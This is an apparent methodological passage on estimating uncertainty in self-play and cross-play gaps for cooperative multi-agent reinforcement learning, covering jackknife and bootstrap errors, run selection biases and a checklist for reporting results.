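In the weak-run example, the true XP is 13, and the true standard error of its estimate from eight runs is 3.72.

| Weak runs | Probability | XP | Usual formula | Unbiased formula | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 16.00 | 0.93 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 31% | 12.57 | 1.08 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
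| 3 | 21% | 9.71 | 1.03 | 3.79 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 9% | 7.43 | 0.89 | 2.85 | 3.02 |

Five or more runs are weak in the remaining 3% of experiments. The unbiased formula and the jackknife both do well when at least one run is weak. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With the usual formula, this interval contains the true XP only when exactly two runs are weak, which happens in 31% of experiments. With the jackknife, the interval contains the true XP in 87% of experiments. This is still below 95%, mostly because a batch without weak runs contains no evidence that weak runs exist.

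### Few runs and several conventions

The same methods fail in the example with four runs and two conventions, where the true standard error is 3.27. The bootstrap column uses the overall average wherever a run is paired with its own copy.

| Split | Probability | Gap | Usual formula | Unbiased formula | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 2.41 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
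| 2 to 2 | 3/8 | 10.67 | 2.27 | none | 0 | 2.67 |

In the even split, removing any one run leaves two runs with one convention and one with the other, so all four recalculated gaps are 10.67 and the jackknife standard error is 0. With a split of three to one, it is 8, more than twice the true value. Disjoint pairs have the same problem. In an even split, the two pairs either both match or both clash, so their standard error is 0, and with a split of three to one it is always 8.

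The unbiased formula does even worse in the even split, giving a variance of −56.9, which has no real square root. Over many experiments, its values of 0, 64 and −56.9 average to the correct 10.67, but that doesn't help someone with a single matrix. When this estimate is zero or negative, Le Minh recommends rejecting no hypothesis and treating every possible value as still open.

The bootstrap comes closest in this example, but it also gives zero when all the runs agree. No method of this kind can account for a convention that none of the runs learned.

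More conventions make the problem worse. If four self-play runs each choose one of ten identical levers, there is a 50% chance that all four choose different ones. Every cross-play cell is then 0, the gap is 1, and every method in the table gives a standard error of zero, even though the true gap is 0.9. A small number of runs can also underestimate the gap, since XP rises from 0 to 0.17 if just two of the four runs choose the same lever.

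Adding runs helps with most of this, but the distribution never becomes a normal bell curve. Ferguson covers the case z1 = 0, which statisticians call degenerate, and the result applies directly to two equally likely conventions. For large S, XP behaves like

12 + 8(Z² − 1)/(S − 1)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Since Z² cannot be negative, XP can fall only slightly below 12, by at most 8/(S − 1), but can rise well above it when the runs happen to agree. Even if a researcher knew the true standard error, an ordinary 95% interval would miss the true value only when the measured gap was too small. It would miss about as often as it should, but always in the direction that flatters the training method.

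The estimated variance doesn't stabilize either. In this example, the unbiased formula gives a negative value in about half of all experiments, even with very many runs. Le Minh proved a related result for tables with separate row and column influences. Under certain technical conditions, the unbiased estimate becomes reliable in large tables only if matching effects of this kind make up a vanishing share of the variance. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a cross-play matrix, because the same runs supply both the rows and the columns, but the estimate fails in the same way.

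Le Minh also offers a test that does not assume a bell curve. It divides the table into independent blocks and measures how much the average varies between them. Its 95% interval extends at least 4.47 block standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96. The guarantee requires many blocks, which few cross-play experiments have. With four disjoint pairs as the blocks in the weak-run example, the interval would extend about 18 points each way, although scores in the game can differ by at most 16 points.

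### How many runs are enough

The number of runs a researcher needs depends on what makes the scores vary. This table gives the true standard errors for the two examples.

| Runs | Two conventions, XP or gap | Weak runs, XP | Weak runs, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.27 | 5.34 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 1.51 | 3.72 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.61 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.36 | 1.84 | 0.63 |

When conventions are equally likely, doubling the number of runs roughly halves the error, because the number of pairs grows about fourfold and no run is better than another on average. When some runs are weak, doubling reduces the error by only about 30%, the normal rate for independent observations. Reducing the standard error of XP to 1 point would take about 108 runs. Reaching the same precision for the gap would take far fewer, because a weak run lowers both SP and XP.

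With only a few runs, a researcher may not see a training method's failures. If each run is weak with probability p, the chance that none of S runs is weak is (1 − p)^S. Four runs with no weak ones are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that produces weak runs up to 53% of the time. With eight runs, that limit falls to 31%, and with 20 it falls to 14%. If one run in ten is weak, a researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one weak run.

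Conventions are easier to detect if each is common. If two conventions are equally likely, six runs have a 97% chance of including both. Wolski and colleagues saw that cross-play scores in Yokai tended to cluster around several values, and chose eight seeds per implementation to capture all the clusters. Eight seeds are enough to find two or three common conventions, but they have a 43% chance of missing one that only a tenth of runs adopt.

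These numbers of runs are practical in some games. Forkel and colleagues' 48 Overcooked runs per setting would very likely include at least one example of any convention or fault that affects one run in ten. In two-player Hanabi, however, 16 runs would take more than 640 hours on one graphics processor with PPO, and more than 3,800 hours with off-belief learning at level 6.

Four runs can still be enough to establish a large difference, such as PPO's rise from 0.31 to 24.10 in four-player Hanabi with a higher entropy coefficient. For luck to explain this rise, nearly all the low-entropy runs would have to be incompatible by chance, and nearly all the high-entropy runs compatible by chance. The evidence is much weaker for small differences near the top of the table. Forkel and colleagues call the improvement in two-player Hanabi from 24.30 to 24.45 apparently significant, based on the usual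 standard errors of about 0.02. Even if the correct errors were three times as large, the difference would be nearly two standard errors, so they may well be right about those runs. But with four runs per method, we can't rule out that one run in five or ten would have learned something incompatible, and a single such run would change the average by far more than 0.15 points.

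## What a report of the gap should contain

Even a correct standard error covers only random variation between the runs in the matrix. Researchers also choose which runs to include, which settings to use and how a trained policy picks its moves. Any of these choices can change the gap considerably, and readers can account for them only if the researchers report them.

### Leaving out the worst run

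Hu and colleagues published two cross-play averages for each of their Hanabi methods, one for all 12 agents and one without the agent that did worst. Readers can use the two averages to calculate how badly that agent did, because it takes part in 22 of the 132 cross-play cells.

| Method | All 12 agents | Without the worst | Worst agent's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 0.0 |
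| SAD + Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 0.5 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 0.5 |
| SAD + both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 20.0 |

Leaving out one agent raises Other-Play's score by almost three points and cuts its gap by about a third, from 8.61 to 5.65. Reporting both averages is helpful because the average without that agent makes the method look better than it is, by hiding that the agent failed with nearly everyone.

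The run that does worst may also be a good one. In the earlier example with two equally likely conventions, four runs split three to one in half of all experiments. The run with the minority convention has the lowest average, and removing it leaves three runs that work together perfectly, so the gap falls from 8 to 0. Across all possible splits, removing the worst run lowers the average measured gap from 8 to 4.

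*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) criticised a similar habit in single-agent research, where some papers reported only their best few runs. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare this practice with experiments on rats, where biologists commonly exclude animals that keep doing badly because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Researchers who train agents rarely have such a reason to exclude failed runs, which are part of what their method produces.

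The interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, can hide the same failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that it gives much narrower intervals than the median. But if one of ten runs is incompatible with all the others, that run accounts for 18 of the 90 cross-play cells, or 20%. All 18 fall in the bottom quarter, so the interquartile mean discards them and the gap disappears.

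### Choosing a setting by its cross-play score

Researchers often try several settings and keep the one with the best cross-play score. If they report that same score, it will tend to be too high, because the winning setting probably had lucky runs.

This bias can be large. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings and none of them helps, so all ten produce the two conventions equally often and have a true gap of 8. With four runs per setting, each setting has a one in eight chance of showing no gap. The chance that at least one setting shows no gap is 74%, and the researcher would choose that one.

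Forkel and colleagues avoided the problem by training four new runs with the coefficient that had done best in their comparison and reporting the new runs' score, 24.45. The result seems stable, since another four runs with the same settings scored 24.48.

Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but point out that luck in the first stage may lead researchers to choose the wrong setting. The new runs give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but that score may understate what the method can do, and its standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the setting.

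*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing the best joint policy found at any point in training. For cross-play, researchers should choose each run's checkpoint by its self-play score. If they chose checkpoints that happened to work well together, they would be using information that separate designers would not have.

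### Filtering out weak runs

Some researchers discard runs with low self-play scores before they calculate the gap, as Wolski and colleagues did with whole implementations in Yokai. The scores then describe two runs that their designers have tested and found able to play, rather than two runs picked at random. In the earlier example where a quarter of runs are weak, the true self-play score is 16, the cross-play score is 13 and the gap is 3. After a filter removes the weak runs, both scores are 20 and the gap is 0.

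The second question is often more practical, but the researchers still need to say how many runs they discarded. If a method fails a quarter of the time, designers need an average of four runs to get three usable agents, a third more than if every run succeeded.

Hu and colleagues' average without the worst agent is harder to justify in this way. The self-play scores of the 12 Other-Play agents were so close together that none can have been below about 23.6, so no reasonable self-play filter would have excluded the agent that averaged half a point with the others. Its designer would have found the problem only by pairing it with agents it hadn't trained with.

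Researchers can also select tasks because they show a gap. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang and colleagues needed teammates with incompatible conventions, so they kept only tasks where teams from different seeds did significantly worse than teams from one seed, and ruled out at least four others. That makes sense for their purpose, but an average gap over the remaining tasks would exaggerate how common the problem is.

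The choice of tasks can change which method appears to be better. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published results from 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, on which QMIX clearly beat an older method, VDN. They then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common selection in the field. On those six, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

### Greedy and sampled actions

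Forkel and colleagues plot scores for both greedy policies and sampled ones, which draw each action at random according to its learned probability. Which version has the larger gap depends on the game. The scores below are for two of their small games, the three-action game and the cat/dog game in which revealing the pet loses 3 points. They follow from the rule used earlier to solve the three-action game, assuming a large population of runs split evenly between the two ways of breaking the symmetry.

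| Game and coefficient | Actions | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, 1.0 | Sampled | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Three actions, 1.0 | Greedy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat/dog, 7.7 | Sampled | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| Cat/dog, 7.7 | Greedy | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In the three-action game, an agent chooses its favourite action 48% of the time and the safe action 41% of the time. When agents sample their actions, the safe action often prevents a clash. Greedy agents never choose it, so their gap is about seven times as large as that of agents that sample. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

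In the cat/dog game, Alice's most probable action is to reveal the pet, but she uses the light 44% of the time, and the light's meaning depends on the run. A greedy Alice never uses the light, so the conflicting meanings never come up. The greedy gap of zero accurately describes how these agents play together, but their policies still contain incompatible conventions, which a partner who used the light would encounter.

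### What differed between the runs

Cross-play is a harder test when the runs differ in more than their seeds. Hu and colleagues trained three seeds for each of four network designs, so 108 of the 132 cross-play cells pair agents with different networks. Their averages therefore mostly measure compatibility between designs, and readers who compare them with results from a single design will probably underestimate the methods.

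Reporting pairings within a setting separately from pairings between settings solves this. Forkel and colleagues did so for 40 Hanabi runs, four at each of ten entropy coefficients. They condensed the 40-by-40 matrix of scores into a 10-by-10 one. Each diagonal cell gives the self-play and cross-play averages for one coefficient, and every other cell gives the cross-play average for two different coefficients. The smaller matrix shows how compatible the seeds are and how far apart two coefficients can be before cooperation breaks down.

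A complete list of settings matters too, though it may not explain every difference. Gorsane and colleagues compared published scores for QMIX on one StarCraft map and found discrepancies even after accounting for the game version, the length of training and every other detail the papers mentioned.

### Why the spread of self-play scores is no substitute

Many papers on reinforcement learning give an average score and its spread across seeds. A small spread suggests that training reliably produces agents of similar quality. The runs may still have learned different conventions, because even completely incompatible conventions can produce identical self-play scores.

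The standard error of self-play scores can be a misleading guide to the size of the gap. In two-player Hanabi with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the standard error is 0.02, but cross-play scores are 9 points lower than self-play scores. In the five-player game, the standard error at the same coefficient is 0.06 and the gap is 23.77 points. At a coefficient of 0.08, the standard error is higher, at 0.35, but the gap is only 2.05 points.

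Forkel and colleagues also trained two-player agents with 18 combinations of the entropy coefficient and λ, the setting that determines how much training relies on the critic. Across these combinations, the correlation between the reported error of the self-play score and the gap is about 0.04. The two largest gaps, 18.85 and 16.49, have self-play errors of 0.08 and 0.03.

That table also shows why researchers should define the number after the "±". One cross-play entry is 7.94 ± 9.60, where 9.60 is a standard error according to the caption. But Hanabi scores lie between 0 and 25, so with four runs the usual formula cannot give a standard error above about 3.5 for that average. The 9.60 is probably the standard deviation of the cells, which is about three and a half times the usual standard error.

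### Borrowing from single-agent guidelines

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Their protocol is to do ten training runs and report 95% confidence intervals, all settings, the code and the raw data. All of this is useful for cross-play, but each independent observation takes two runs, so ten runs give only five.

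Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors, which are like intervals with a low confidence level. They think it is more sensible to choose a level and report that interval. For a few roughly normal scores, researchers get a 95% interval by multiplying the standard error by a value from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten scores and 4.30 for three. Ten runs make only five disjoint pairs, so the multiplier for pair scores is 2.78. With four runs there are only two pairs, and the multiplier is 12.7.

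Intervals from a few runs can also be too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared intervals from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks, the intervals were wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs had happened to agree. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrapped 95% intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds per method and task. For two-player Hanabi, 100 seeds would take more than 4,000 hours on one graphics processor for a single setting. Few researchers can run that many seeds, so publishing the whole matrix is especially important.

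*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also recommends calculating an interval for the difference between two scores when their intervals overlap. This advice is about comparing two competing methods, but it applies to the gap as well because the gap is also a difference between two averages.

### A specimen report

For example, one table row gives a self-play score of 24.51 ± 0.02 and a cross-play score of 15.45 ± 1.89 for two-player Hanabi with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. The caption and surrounding text add that there were four runs, the policies were greedy, and each score is an average over 5,000 games. Forkel and colleagues also state that they used the usual formula for the standard errors.

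A reader can conclude from this that the agents play very well with their own partners and much worse with others. The row doesn't show which pairings failed. At least three quite different patterns would produce the same cross-play average and the same printed error, assuming that it makes no difference who moves first:

| Pattern among the six pairs of runs | Higher pairs | Lower pairs | Usual error | Jackknife error |
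|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of two runs | 2 pairs at 24.3 | 4 pairs at 11.0 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Three similar runs and one odd one | 3 pairs at 21.7 | 3 pairs at 9.2 | 1.89 | 6.3 |
| One pair that fails badly | 5 pairs at 18.3 | 1 pair at 1.4 | 1.89 | 4.9 |

The first pattern suggests two conventions, each working almost perfectly within its own group. The third suggests moderate trouble in all pairings and a disastrous result in one. A researcher would look for different causes, and the score of the worst pairing alone (11.0, 9.2 or 1.4) would distinguish the three patterns. The jackknife error of zero in the first row is the failure described in the previous section, so even a better formula can't replace the matrix.

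If the second pattern were the true one, a completed report could read as follows. The pattern, the scoring rule for lost lives and the statement about omitted runs are invented for illustration, but the averages and settings are from Forkel and colleagues.

> Four runs of independent PPO in two-player Hanabi scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, a gap of 9.06. The jackknife standard error of both the cross-play score and the gap is 6.3, and four runs are too few for a useful 95% interval. The runs shared one program, one network design, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a λ of 0.9, and differed only in seed. The researchers trained no other runs at this setting. All policies were greedy. Each of the 16 cells in the score matrix is an average over 5,000 games, and a team that lost all three lives scored zero. Runs 1, 2 and 3 scored 21.7 with one another, and each scored 9.2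 with run 4, the lowest score in the matrix. The appendix gives the full matrix. As a baseline, the researchers chose an entropy coefficient of 0.05 by its cross-play score and then trained four new runs with it, which scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. The experiment included no outside partners.

With two disjoint pairs, one scoring 21.7 and the other 9.2, the 95% interval would extend about 80 points in each direction, even though the game's maximum score is 25.

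The last sentence of the specimen is enough for a study of compatibility between seeds, but a claim about people or other programs needs its own test. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* paired Other-Play agents with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. The agents averaged 12.18 with Clone Bot and 17.36 in cross-play. The real difference may be larger, because the cross-play teams combined three different agents, while the teams with Clone Bot always included two copies of the same agent, which is usually easier.

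### What to include

- The self-play score, the cross-play score and the gap, each with a standard error or interval that allows for shared runs, and the formula used.
- The number of training runs, the number of games per cell, the scoring rules, and whether the policies were greedy or sampled.
- The full matrix, as numbers in a file if it is too large to print. For teams of three or more, also how the researchers combined the runs.
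- The worst pairing and its score.
- Everything that differed between the runs, with separate averages for pairs that differ only in seed.
- Every selection rule for runs, checkpoints, settings and tasks, with the number discarded and the scores before and after.
- A simple baseline, such as PPO, with as much effort spent on tuning it for cross-play as on the new method.
- A test with outside partners, if the researchers make any claim about such partners.
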